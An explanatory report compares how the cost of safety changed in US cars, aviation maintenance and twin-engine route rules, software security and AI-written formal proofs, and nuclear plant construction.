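A companion study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), compares the costs with the deaths, injuries and crashes that the equipment prevented. It also counts the extra fuel burned to carry the equipment, which weighed 34 pounds in an average 1968 car and 239 pounds in a 2019 one. The cost for cars and light trucks together was $1.05 trillion from 1968 to 2019.

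Simons and colleagues value the benefits at $17.3 trillion counting avoided early deaths and lost quality of life, or $3.7 trillion counting only avoided economic losses, such as medical care, lost work and damaged property. Each dollar therefore bought about $16.50 of benefits on the broad measure and $3.50 on the narrow one. The required equipment accounted for 56% of the cost and 63% of the net benefits, so the standards did not simply force carmakers to add poor-value items they had avoided.

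In 2019 alone, the cost was $38 billion and the benefits were $882 billion on the broad measure, a ratio of 23 to 1. On the narrow measure, the ratio was 5 to 1. Both ratios are better than the averages for the whole period, even though the cost per car was at its highest.

This does not mean that the newest equipment was the best value. Most of the 2019 cost was for vehicles sold that year, but the benefits came from every vehicle on the road and from injuries that people had avoided in earlier years. Higher wages had also raised the value of each injury avoided. Many more people were wearing seat belts, which increased the benefit of equipment that cars had carried since 1968. Simons and colleagues do not count what governments and others spent on persuading people to wear them.

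A regulator considering one more device needs to know the costs and benefits of that device, which can be far from the average. Antilock brakes had the fastest learning rate of the five but were still the most expensive item on the 2019 bill. In 1996, NHTSA shelved the idea of requiring them in cars because studies had failed to show significant net benefits. They became required about a decade later only because NHTSA decided to require electronic stability control, which cannot work without them.

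## Aviation: less maintenance per aircraft, costly certification per design

Carmakers made cars safer mainly by adding equipment. Airlines added equipment too, but in the 1960s they also discovered that much of their routine maintenance did nothing to prevent failures, so they stopped it. Later, as engines became more reliable, airlines could cross oceans with two engines instead of three or four. Both changes lowered the cost of a given level of safety. But getting a new design approved is still slow and expensive, so manufacturers have a strong reason to modify an old one instead.

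### Maintenance that did not prevent failures

In the 1950s, airlines assumed that every part of an aircraft wears out at a fairly predictable age, so mechanics removed parts at fixed intervals, took them apart, replaced whatever was worn and put them back. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, found that some types of engine kept failing however often airlines overhauled them. In 1960 the FAA and the airlines set up a joint group to find out why.

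The method that grew out of this work is named after *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report that Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines wrote for the US Department of Defense. Overhauling a part at a fixed age helps only if older parts are more likely to fail. Nowlan and Heap compared failure rates with age for United's components and found that only 11% began to wear out at a particular age, while 68% were most likely to fail when new.

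For that 68%, an overhaul can do harm because it returns the part to the period when it is most likely to fail. Suppose a pump has a 3% chance of failing in its first 100 hours and a 1% chance in every 100 hours after that. If mechanics leave such pumps alone after the first 100 hours, they can expect about 10 failures per 100 pumps in each 1,000 hours. Overhauling the pumps every 1,000 hours raises that to about 12 and adds the cost of the overhauls.

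Simple parts such as tyres have a clear wear-out point because they have one main way of failing. A complex part can fail in dozens of ways, each at a different age, so it usually has none.

Under the new method, engineers begin with the consequences of a failure. It might endanger the aircraft, delay a flight or merely cost money to repair. It might also stay hidden, as when a backup system breaks and nobody notices until the main system breaks too. They then choose among four kinds of task:

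- inspecting a part for early signs of failure, such as a small crack
- reworking it before it reaches a set age
- discarding it before it reaches a set age
- checking for hidden failures that have already happened

Engineers schedule rework for a part only if failure records show that it wears out. If no maintenance task would prevent a dangerous failure, the manufacturer has to redesign the part. If the failure is harmless and no task is worth its cost, the airline lets the part run until it breaks.

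Nowlan and Heap compared the Douglas DC-8, which entered service in 1959 under the old policy, with two jets from the early 1970s.

| | DC-8 | Later jet |
|---|---|---|
| Items due for scheduled overhaul in the first maintenance programme | 339 | 7 (Douglas DC-10) |
| United's labour on major structural inspections before the interval between them reached 20,000 flight hours | More than 4 million hours | 66,000 hours (Boeing 747) |

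Jet engines were among the items that no longer had a fixed overhaul age. The change cut the stock of spare engines airlines needed to cover for those in the workshop by more than half, at a time when an engine for a large aircraft cost over $1 million. Nowlan and Heap reported that reliability did not suffer, and improved where mechanics could look for specific signs of trouble.

The inspection figures probably overstate what the method alone achieved. United's engineers had learned how jet structures age partly through those 4 million hours of work on the DC-8, and the 747 benefited from that knowledge. The figures also cover selected tasks rather than an airline's whole maintenance bill. Even so, the drop from 339 items to seven is too abrupt to come from mechanics getting quicker at overhauls. It came from a redesign of the procedure that depended on years of failure records.

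### Two engines instead of four

Failure records also changed how many engines an airliner needed. American rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, so that an aircraft that lost one engine could land before losing the other. The limit suited the piston engines of the time. According to DeSantis's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (2013), a history of the rule, these engines failed about once every 4,000 hours in 1952, and a double failure occurred about once every 8 million flight hours.

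The second figure follows from the first. If each engine fails at a rate r per hour and the nearest airport is T hours away, the rate of losing both engines is roughly

double-failure rate = 2 × r² × T

If each engine fails at a rate of r per hour, one of the two fails at a rate of 2r, and the chance that the other fails within the next T hours is about r × T. Double failures therefore occur at a rate of about 2r²T. Halving r makes a double failure a quarter as likely, so an aircraft can fly much further from an airport at the same risk.

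In 1985 the FAA began to approve longer routes under a programme called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine aircraft. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) sets out the conditions for approval. A combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service. Its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns could be no more than about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, or 0.02 for routes up to 180 minutes. The last column below applies the formula to these limits.

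| Engines | Hours per shutdown, each engine | Time to an airport | Flight hours per double failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engines, 1952 | 4,000 | 1 hour | 8 million |
| Limit for 120-minute routes | 20,000 | 2 hours | 100 million |
| Limit for 180-minute routes | 50,000 | 3 hours | about 420 million |
| Rate the industry later achieved | 100,000 | 3 hours | about 1.7 billion |

The calculation overstates the risk because an aircraft spends only part of its flight at the furthest point from an airport, but it also understates the risk by treating the two engine failures as independent. A fuel leak, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines, can stop them together. In 2001 a twin-engine airliner lost all its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic and glided to an airport. ETOPS rules therefore restrict identical work on both engines at the same time and also cover fuel planning.

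The first ETOPS passenger flight, a TWA Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris in February 1985, never went more than 75 minutes from an airport and saved only 76 nautical miles. ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Airways reports that in 2011 the FAA approved a version of the Boeing 777 for routes up to 330 minutes from an airport.

Airlines saved money because they had fewer engines to buy, fuel and maintain. ETOPS also added costs, since each aircraft needed at least three independent generators, fire protection that lasted through a long diversion, and extra checks before departure. The airlines' choice of aircraft suggests the savings were much larger than these costs. DeSantis, citing Boeing, puts the economic effect in the billions of dollars, though Boeing sold twin-engine aircraft and so had an interest in a high estimate.

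Extended flight by two-engine aircraft is one of the clearest cases of a fixed safety target becoming cheaper to meet. As engines became more reliable, aircraft no longer needed spare ones. The FAA's 2003 proposal, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes*, aimed to let two-engine aircraft use the same routes as larger ones with no substantial change in overall risk.

A critic could reply that the industry used more reliable engines to save money when it might have used them to make flying safer. *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990) asked why manufacturers had not put the new engines on three- and four-engine aircraft, which would then have had both reliable engines and extra ones. It also noted that one transatlantic airline had lost much of its ETOPS authority in 1989 after too many engine failures.

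The objection is reasonable, but it holds only if the engines would have become just as reliable without ETOPS. Before ETOPS, the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best the industry could do. The rate later fell to 0.01 or lower, and the FAA credits design changes and maintenance that manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets within the ETOPS limits. Long routes were valuable, and a manufacturer could sell aircraft for them only if its engines met a measured standard. Aircraft with more than two engines also benefited from the improvements.

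### The fixed cost of a new design

Savings on maintenance and engines recur with every aircraft, while approving the design is a fixed cost. Before an airline can fly a new model, the regulator must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules. John Downer, who studies the regulation of dangerous technologies at the University of Bristol, writes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that assessing a new airliner takes hundreds of highly qualified people several years and costs millions of dollars. The delay adds further costs.

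Software makes up a growing part of this work. Manufacturers usually show that it is safe by following DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that regulators accept. The standard assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. The coverage rules in the table come from Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that tests must cover |
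|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every decision and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Level A adds a requirement that testers show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys the brakes if the wheels are on the ground and either the throttle is idle or the pilot has selected reverse thrust. One test can run the statement that deploys the brakes, and two can make the decision come out both ways. Showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself takes at least four tests. Engineers must also trace the code to written requirements and keep evidence of each review.

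Published estimates of this cost are rough. Vance Hilderman, a certification consultant, wrote in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014) that the previous version, DO-178B, had raised costs by 20–40% and that DO-178C could add more. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* gives an increase of 25–40% over projects that don't need to comply. Synopsys, which sold tools for checking code, put certification at $25 to $100 per line, or up to twice that for the most critical software. At those rates, certifying a 100,000-line program would cost between $2.5 million and $20 million.

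All three estimates come from businesses that sell help with certification and benefit if customers expect it to be expensive. The percentages also depend on how careful a company would have been without the standard. None of the figures covers one kind of software over time, so they don't show whether certification has become cheaper.

Reusing development processes seems to lower the cost of compliance. Hilderman says that compliance is never cheap, "certainly not on the first project", which implies that later projects cost less. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D*, European regulators let companies keep using established DO-178B processes for new projects if those processes have no known deficiencies. A company can then spread the cost of building and proving a process over several products. Certifying each program is another fixed cost, which is lowest per aircraft for models that sell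 in large numbers.

### Derivative designs and the 737 MAX

A manufacturer can avoid part of this cost by modifying an aircraft that already has a type certificate. Regulators then focus on the changes and accept much of the earlier evidence for the rest. Airlines save money too, because pilots need less retraining and mechanics can keep many of their tools and spare parts.

Boeing has relied on this approach for the 737, which entered service in 1968. Aviation journalist David Learmount says the latest versions have modern electronic displays and flight computers laid over power-assisted cranks and pulleys. For the 737 MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Engineers compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

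The software relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not lift its order until November 2020.

Boeing's wish to keep the MAX close to earlier 737s influenced these decisions. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In January 2020 the company estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion, enough to pay the Southwest discount on 18,000 aircraft, which is more than all the 737s ever built.

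The comparison covers only the saving on training. A completely new aircraft would have cost Boeing many billions of dollars and taken years longer, so it is hard to say whether the company would have done better to design one. The crashes do show that evidence from an earlier design supports the safety of a modified aircraft only where the modification leaves that evidence valid. Engineers could not learn how MCAS would behave from decades of safe flights in earlier 737s, because those aircraft did not have it.

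Software certification could not make up for this. DO-178C is a way to check that a program meets its requirements, and MCAS largely met its own. The mistake was in the requirements and the assumptions behind them. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognize and correct the problem quickly. Such an optimistic judgement makes certification cheaper because the company has to produce less evidence.

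### How much safer flying became

Flying has become much safer despite such failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured the risk that a passenger dies as a result of boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world. MIT News gives the results of their 2024 study:

| Period | Death risk per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

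The risk per boarding fell to about a thirty-ninth of its original level, or by roughly 7% a year. The last period includes both MAX crashes. Counting boardings makes sense because each flight has one takeoff and one landing, whatever its length, but it means the result isn't directly comparable with the hundredfold fall per passenger-kilometre that Barak cites.

The risk of dying on a flight varies widely between countries. In an earlier study, also covered by MIT News, Barnett put the risk for 2008–17 at one death per 33.1 million boardings in the countries with the safest airlines, a group that included the United States, Japan and the European Union members. Those countries were already more than twice as safe as the whole world was in 2018–22. Single accidents also affect the death rate more as deaths become rarer. In January 2025, a collision near Washington between a passenger jet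 and an army helicopter killed more than 60 people (Fortune, 2025).

These figures do not include costs. Airliners seem to have no equivalent of the yearly record that NHTSA keeps for cars, so it is unclear whether the total cost of safety rose or fell as a share of the cost of flying.

### Downer's explanation

Regulators require some critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. A single test system would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers therefore combine tests with calculation. If each of two components has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Downer objects that engineers cannot establish independence to that standard, and that no test reproduces everything an aircraft will meet in service.

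Jets are nevertheless about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers rely on service experience more than the official account suggests. They build thousands of similar aircraft, investigate failures and near misses, and correct what they find, which he calls "recursive practice". They also keep each new design close to the last, which he calls "design stability". On this view, an assessment of a new jet is accurate mainly because the jet closely resembles earlier ones.

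ETOPS fits this account well. At the limit of 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, a fleet would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, enough for a rough direct estimate. The rate of double failures, once in hundreds of millions of hours, still had to be calculated. Regulators guarded against errors in that calculation by extending routes in steps while monitoring shutdown rates.

Boeing had less experience to draw on when it built the 787, its first completely new design since the 777. The aircraft used large lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners. Two of them failed in January 2013, and the FAA grounded the 787, the first grounding of an airliner model since 1979. DeSantis concluded that regulators should treat new technologies as cautiously as they had treated long flights by twin-engine aircraft. But the rest of the 787 was also new and did not cause a grounding,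 so novelty alone doesn't predict failure.

The 777 doesn't fit a strict version of the argument as well. The FAA approved it for long ocean routes in 1995 without the usual service record. Boeing had to show that the new aircraft avoided design flaws found in earlier ones, and to put the aircraft and engines through demanding tests. According to Airways, European regulators at first allowed it to fly only up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport, and wanted trouble-free service before they would allow 180. The 777's later record suggests that experience can carry over to a substantially new design if engineers study past failures systematically, as United did when it planned maintenance for the 747.

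In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, a 2024 essay, Downer attributes the 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, not to the hidden uncertainties that experience gradually removes. On this account, the crashes are not a counterexample to the benefits of experience, even though the MAX was a modest update of one of the most familiar aircraft in the world. Downer adds that regulators examine "light modifications" less closely than new designs but can never define exactly what counts as light.

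That reply is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test. If a modified aircraft flies safely, its success supports design stability, and if it crashes, one can say that the modification was not light after all. Downer would need a way to judge the size of a change before anyone knows the outcome. Counting altered parts might have made MCAS look like a small change, but checking whether one faulty sensor could now move a major control surface would have shown that it was a large one.

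Keeping designs stable for safety also means that some better aircraft arrive years late or are never built, a loss that does not appear in maintenance and certification records. Downer writes that manufacturers delayed or gave up new materials and technologies that promised a commercial advantage, because they did not yet understand how these might fail.

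## Secure software: protections whose running cost fell close to zero

Aircraft makers avoid new designs partly because regulators must approve each one. Software makers change their products constantly, but they can copy a finished program for almost nothing, so the fixed cost of developing a protection is spread over every copy. A protection also adds overhead, which is extra computing work each time the program runs. High overhead kept several good protections out of use for years. Most of them spread only after engineers found a way to do the work faster or before the program ran.

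### Encrypted web traffic

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it first performs a handshake with the server. The browser checks the server's identity, and the two agree on a secret key for encrypting everything that follows. The protocol is called TLS (formerly SSL), and web addresses that use it begin with "https". On a busy server, the handshake can take more computation than any other step, because it involves arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long.

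In *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers* (2002), Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach estimated how much each part of the protocol slowed a server. They found that special hardware for the handshake was worth buying for online shops, where most connections needed a new handshake. Sites whose visitors could resume an earlier session might do better to buy a faster ordinary processor.

In 2010, one processor core could still serve only about 1,000 small encrypted pages a second if each needed a new handshake, compared with about 10,000 unencrypted ones, an overhead of 900%. Only about one active domain in 200 offered encryption. Yet in January of that year, Google made encryption the default for every Gmail user without adding any machines. According to ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), the write-up of a talk by Google engineers, encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on Gmail's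 front-end servers and added less than 2% to network traffic.

Both figures can be right, because overhead depends on how much other work the server does. ImperialViolet gives 1,500 handshakes per second per core, or about 0.7 milliseconds each. That is about seven times as long as a simple page, which takes 0.1 milliseconds. But if a mail user makes 50 requests over one connection, and each takes 2 milliseconds to answer, the handshake adds only 0.7% to 100 milliseconds of work.

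Much of the saving since 2000 therefore came from faster processors, which chipmakers developed for other reasons. The rest came from redesign. Intel added instructions to its chips for AES, a common encryption method. Google cut the memory its encryption software used per connection from 50 kilobytes to about 5. Its engineers also worked to reduce delay. A full handshake required two round trips between browser and server before any data could flow, and a change called False Start cut that to one. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol, made a single round trip standard.

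The encryption that added so little to Gmail's computing load was weaker than a site would use today. ImperialViolet's handshake speed assumed 1,024-bit keys, and most large sites then preferred a cipher called RC4 because it was fast. Researchers later found practical weaknesses in RC4, and the internet's standards body banned it from TLS in 2015. Sites also moved to 2,048-bit keys, which take several times as much computation. ImperialViolet noted that a stronger type of handshake, which protects recorded traffic even if someone later steals the server's key, ran at about half the speed. Newer mathematics for the handshake and faster chips have since offset most of this extra load. Web encryption thus came to need little computing power while its safety target rose, which did not happen with American cars.

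In addition to processor time, site owners used to pay for certificates, often tens or hundreds of dollars a year, and install them by hand. A certificate is a digital document that proves a server's identity and is signed by an organization that browsers trust. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that opened to the public in December 2015, issues certificates for free. A program on the owner's server proves that it controls the domain, for example by placing a file at an agreed address, then installs the certificate and renews it before it expires.

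This is an example of standardization, since one automated procedure serves every site. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued more than 538 million certificates, so the fixed cost per certificate was tiny, and sponsors and donors paid it. Unlike the checks for the most expensive certificates, the automated check verifies only that the applicant controls a domain, not which business runs it, so a fraudster with a plausible domain name can get a certificate too.

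### Memory errors and the cost of checking for them

Programs written in C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, can read or write memory they should not touch. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program might set aside 16 bytes for a name and copy in whatever a visitor types. A 20-byte name overwrites the next four bytes, which might hold part of the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take over the program. In a use-after-free, another common memory-safety bug, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, when that memory may already hold something else.

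According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, these bugs account for the vast majority of the previously unknown flaws that Google's Project Zero team has recorded in real attacks.

A program could catch every overflow by checking each memory access against the size of the block being accessed. This is slow in C because a pointer, the value a program uses to find data, records where the data starts but not where it ends. The protection has to store the size separately and look it up at each access. To catch use-after-free bugs, it must also track which memory is still in use.

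Szekeres, Payer and colleagues surveyed such defences in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013). One of the most complete increased running time by 116% on average, so a company with 10,000 fully loaded servers would have needed 11,600 more. The survey found that defences with an overhead above roughly 10% tended not to be widely adopted. Software makers had instead adopted partial measures with little overhead, such as placing data at unpredictable addresses, which made the bugs harder to exploit but did not remove them.

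Some of these checks now slow programs very little. In 2024 Google reported that turning on bounds checks in its C++ standard library, the set of ready-made components that most C++ programs use, slowed its services by an average of 0.30%. Better compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, help explain this. If a loop goes through a list from the first item to the last, a good compiler can often work out that every check will pass and leave the checks out. Compilers can also use records of how a program normally runs to speed up its busiest parts.

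The drop from 116% to 0.30% overstates the progress, because the two defences do not provide the same protection. Google's checks protect lists and strings that store their own length, but they do not cover ordinary pointers or catch use-after-free bugs. Google got most of the reduction by choosing accesses that could be checked with little overhead.

### Rust in Android

Rust, a programming language first released in a stable version in 2015, provides stronger protection in a different way. Its compiler builds a program only if it can establish that the program will not use memory after freeing it. Most of the checking therefore happens once, before release, though some bounds checks remain at run time. Much of the work shifts from the computer to the programmers, who have to learn the language and write code that passes the compiler's checks.

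Google now uses Rust for much of the new low-level code in Android, its phone operating system. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that memory-safety bugs had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The share fell mainly because there were fewer memory-safety bugs, rather than more bugs of other kinds. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024.

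Google expected Rust to improve security but was surprised that it also sped up development. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review, where other programmers check the work before accepting it. Google also withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. If Rust caused even part of these differences, safer code may cost Google less to produce, which would make the cost of safety negative.

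Vander Stoep limited the comparison to Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages, but nobody assigned the work to Rust or C++ at random. Developers may prefer Rust for new, self-contained components and use C++ to change old, tangled code, which is harder to review in any language. Review times and withdrawals also leave out the cost of training programmers and connecting Rust to existing C++. Rust's advantage in review time grew between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects the reason was the team's growing expertise, which would mean that practice added to the gains from the redesign.

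The post reports a thousandfold reduction in the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

Chance alone cannot explain such a large gap, even though the Rust estimate rests on one near-miss. If bugs turn up at random, a count of one is compatible at the 95% confidence level with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A more serious concern is that the Rust code is young. Researchers and attackers have had much longer to search the old C and C++ code, so some of the bugs in the Rust code may not have been found yet.

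About 4% of the Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer may do things the compiler cannot check. At the C and C++ rate, those lines alone would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks contain fewer because Rust still applies most of its checks inside them, programmers wrap them in safe interfaces, and reviewers look at them more closely.

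### Mathematical proof, by people and by AI

Formal verification goes further than Rust's compiler. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

The proof itself adds no overhead, because the work is finished before the program runs. Early projects paid a running cost anyway, since they had to simplify their programs to make a proof possible. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ended up with an operating-system kernel about ten times slower as a result. (The kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart.)

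The seL4 kernel, which Australian researchers finished verifying in 2009, avoided most of that penalty. It could pass a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned machine instructions. The proof did not yet cover the fast version of seL4's message code, though the team expected no special difficulty in adding it.

The remaining cost was labour. The proof took about 20 person-years. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of them. About nine of the person-years went into tools and proof libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 went into seL4 itself. The team estimated that repetition and standardization would cut the work for a similar kernel by 45%, from 11 person-years to six.

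microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), from the blog of seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser, puts the cost at under $400 per line without the one-off tools, or two to three times that of a comparable unverified kernel. It adds that the team could have saved about a third of the proof effort by stopping at an intermediate version written in Haskell, a language that is easier to reason about, though this would have left the C code unproved.

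AI has since taken over most of the proof writing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

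The twenty person-years spent on one kernel and the few weeks spent on 123 libraries produced different kinds of proof. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, whatever input under 64 megabytes they received. An image library that returned a black square for every picture could still meet this standard. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel does as well as whether it crashes.

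The newer proofs are stronger in another respect, because they apply to the compiled program and so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them. The original seL4 proof stopped at the C code. The table also includes a third project, from Google DeepMind. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

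| | seL4 kernel | 123 libraries | Signal's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof establishes | The kernel behaves only as its specification allows | 239 test programs never crash or misuse memory | Attackers cannot break specified secrecy and identity guarantees |
| Code it applies to | C source code | Compiled code for RISC-V processors | Compiled code for 64-bit Arm processors |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |
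| What it takes on trust | The compiler, start-up code and assembly code | A model of Linux and the processor, with one task running at a time | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules |

The figure of 180 million lines comes from OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project. Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. By either count, the AI-written proofs are far longer than anything people would write by hand, so a proof's length is no longer a good guide to its cost.

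The fuzz tests also saved work on specifications. Each test already implied the property to prove, so Anthropic could apply one kind of specification hundreds of times. Specifying what a library should compute usually takes more thought, but the project included some specifications of that kind too. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's compression code follows its published standard.

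The small Unix-like kernel xv6 is a closer comparison to seL4. Researchers recently verified it in 102 days, including the time they spent building their method. Because this is elapsed time and xv6 is a different program, dividing one figure by the other would not give a rate of progress. The result still suggests that verifying a kernel takes much less effort than it did in 2009.

The mechanism is redesign, because an AI model replaces the human proof writer and the checker stays the same. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this works so well because, however many mistakes the model makes, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Few other safety measures have such a cheap and reliable test of whether the work is right.

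However, the checker cannot verify that a specification describes what people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. In the Signal project, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents produced the proofs on their own. The project had about one trusted line that someone could have got wrong for every 250 lines of proof. The xv6 researchers found 11 bugs in the kernel, but also one in the processor description they relied on and another in the tool that translated that description.

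The methods are also spreading to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors. These processors are found in most PCs and servers, and their instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V.

### Why the total bill can still rise

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the result, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. An attacker can detect these traces by timing later steps and use them to work out secrets such as passwords.

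The main software fix for Meltdown separated the operating system's memory from each program's more strictly, so the processor did extra work whenever a program made a request to the operating system. Programs that rarely made such requests hardly slowed down. Netflix engineer Brendan Gregg expected an overhead of 0.1% to 6% on the company's cloud systems before any tuning. Intel later built protection against Meltdown into new processors, so those chips don't need the software fix.

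Spectre has been harder to eliminate. In 2022 researchers described a related attack, Retbleed, and found that the patches against it added overheads of 14% on AMD processors and 39% on Intel ones. For a decade or more, processors had been fast partly because they skipped a protection that almost nobody knew they needed. People can therefore underestimate the overhead of meeting a fixed safety target until someone discovers a new attack. A proof about a program doesn't necessarily rule out attacks like Spectre, because they exploit processor behaviour that an ordinary model of the instructions leaves out.

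Old code is another expense. Google's figures show that new code can be cheap to write in Rust, but they offer little evidence on the cost of converting existing C and C++. The Android Open Source Project notes that memory-safety bugs are especially costly to fix and test in the low-level code that device makers have customized. Automatic conversion would help, and OpenNET reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has announced a project to translate C into Rust.

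Changing verified code can also take a lot of work. The seL4 team once altered less than 5% of its kernel to make a common operation more efficient, and needed about a person-year to repair the proof because the change affected assumptions it relied on throughout the kernel. AI may reduce the work of repairing proofs, as it has for writing the first ones, but a system that changes every week will need repairs much more often than seL4 did.

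Attackers also benefit from cheaper techniques. In 2026 Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to search open-source software. It flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, carefully checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% of the ones they checked were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

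An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws, so defenders have to hurry. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. If each of the 3,900 flaws took two days of skilled work to check and fix, the total would be about 35 person-years, more than the seL4 project needed. Finding a flaw had become much cheaper, but the maintainers of the affected software had more security work to pay for than before.

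## Nuclear power: costs that rose with experience

American utilities built more than a hundred nuclear plants, and the later ones generally cost far more than the early ones, even after adjusting for inflation. Researchers call this pattern negative learning because the learning rate (the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output) is below zero. A utility has to pay people to pour the concrete, weld the steel and check the safety systems on site for each plant, whereas a software company can copy a finished protection onto every server it runs.

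### What overnight cost measures

Most studies of reactor costs use the overnight construction cost, which is what a plant would cost if builders could finish it overnight. It covers materials, equipment, labour, engineering and supervision, but not interest on money borrowed during construction. Analysts usually divide it by the plant's capacity, so a 1,000-megawatt plant that costs $3 billion before interest has an overnight cost of $3,000 per kilowatt.

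Leaving out interest hides much of the cost of delay. If the utility spends the $3 billion evenly over five years and borrows at 8%, it owes about $0.7 billion in interest when the plant opens. If the same work takes ten years, it owes about $1.5 billion, but the overnight cost is still $3,000 per kilowatt. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those shares, the total cost would have risen by 86% even if the overnight cost had stayed the same.

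Overnight cost also covers the whole plant, including the turbines, the offices and the payroll taxes. NHTSA's engineers priced each safety part of a car separately, but the main reactor studies don't separate safety costs from the rest. A rising overnight cost is therefore only indirect evidence about the cost of safety measures.

### The American record

Eash-Gates and colleagues collected the overnight costs of 107 American plants and calculated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that the cost per kilowatt multiplied by 2.15 each time total capacity doubled. Three doublings at that rate raise the cost about tenfold.

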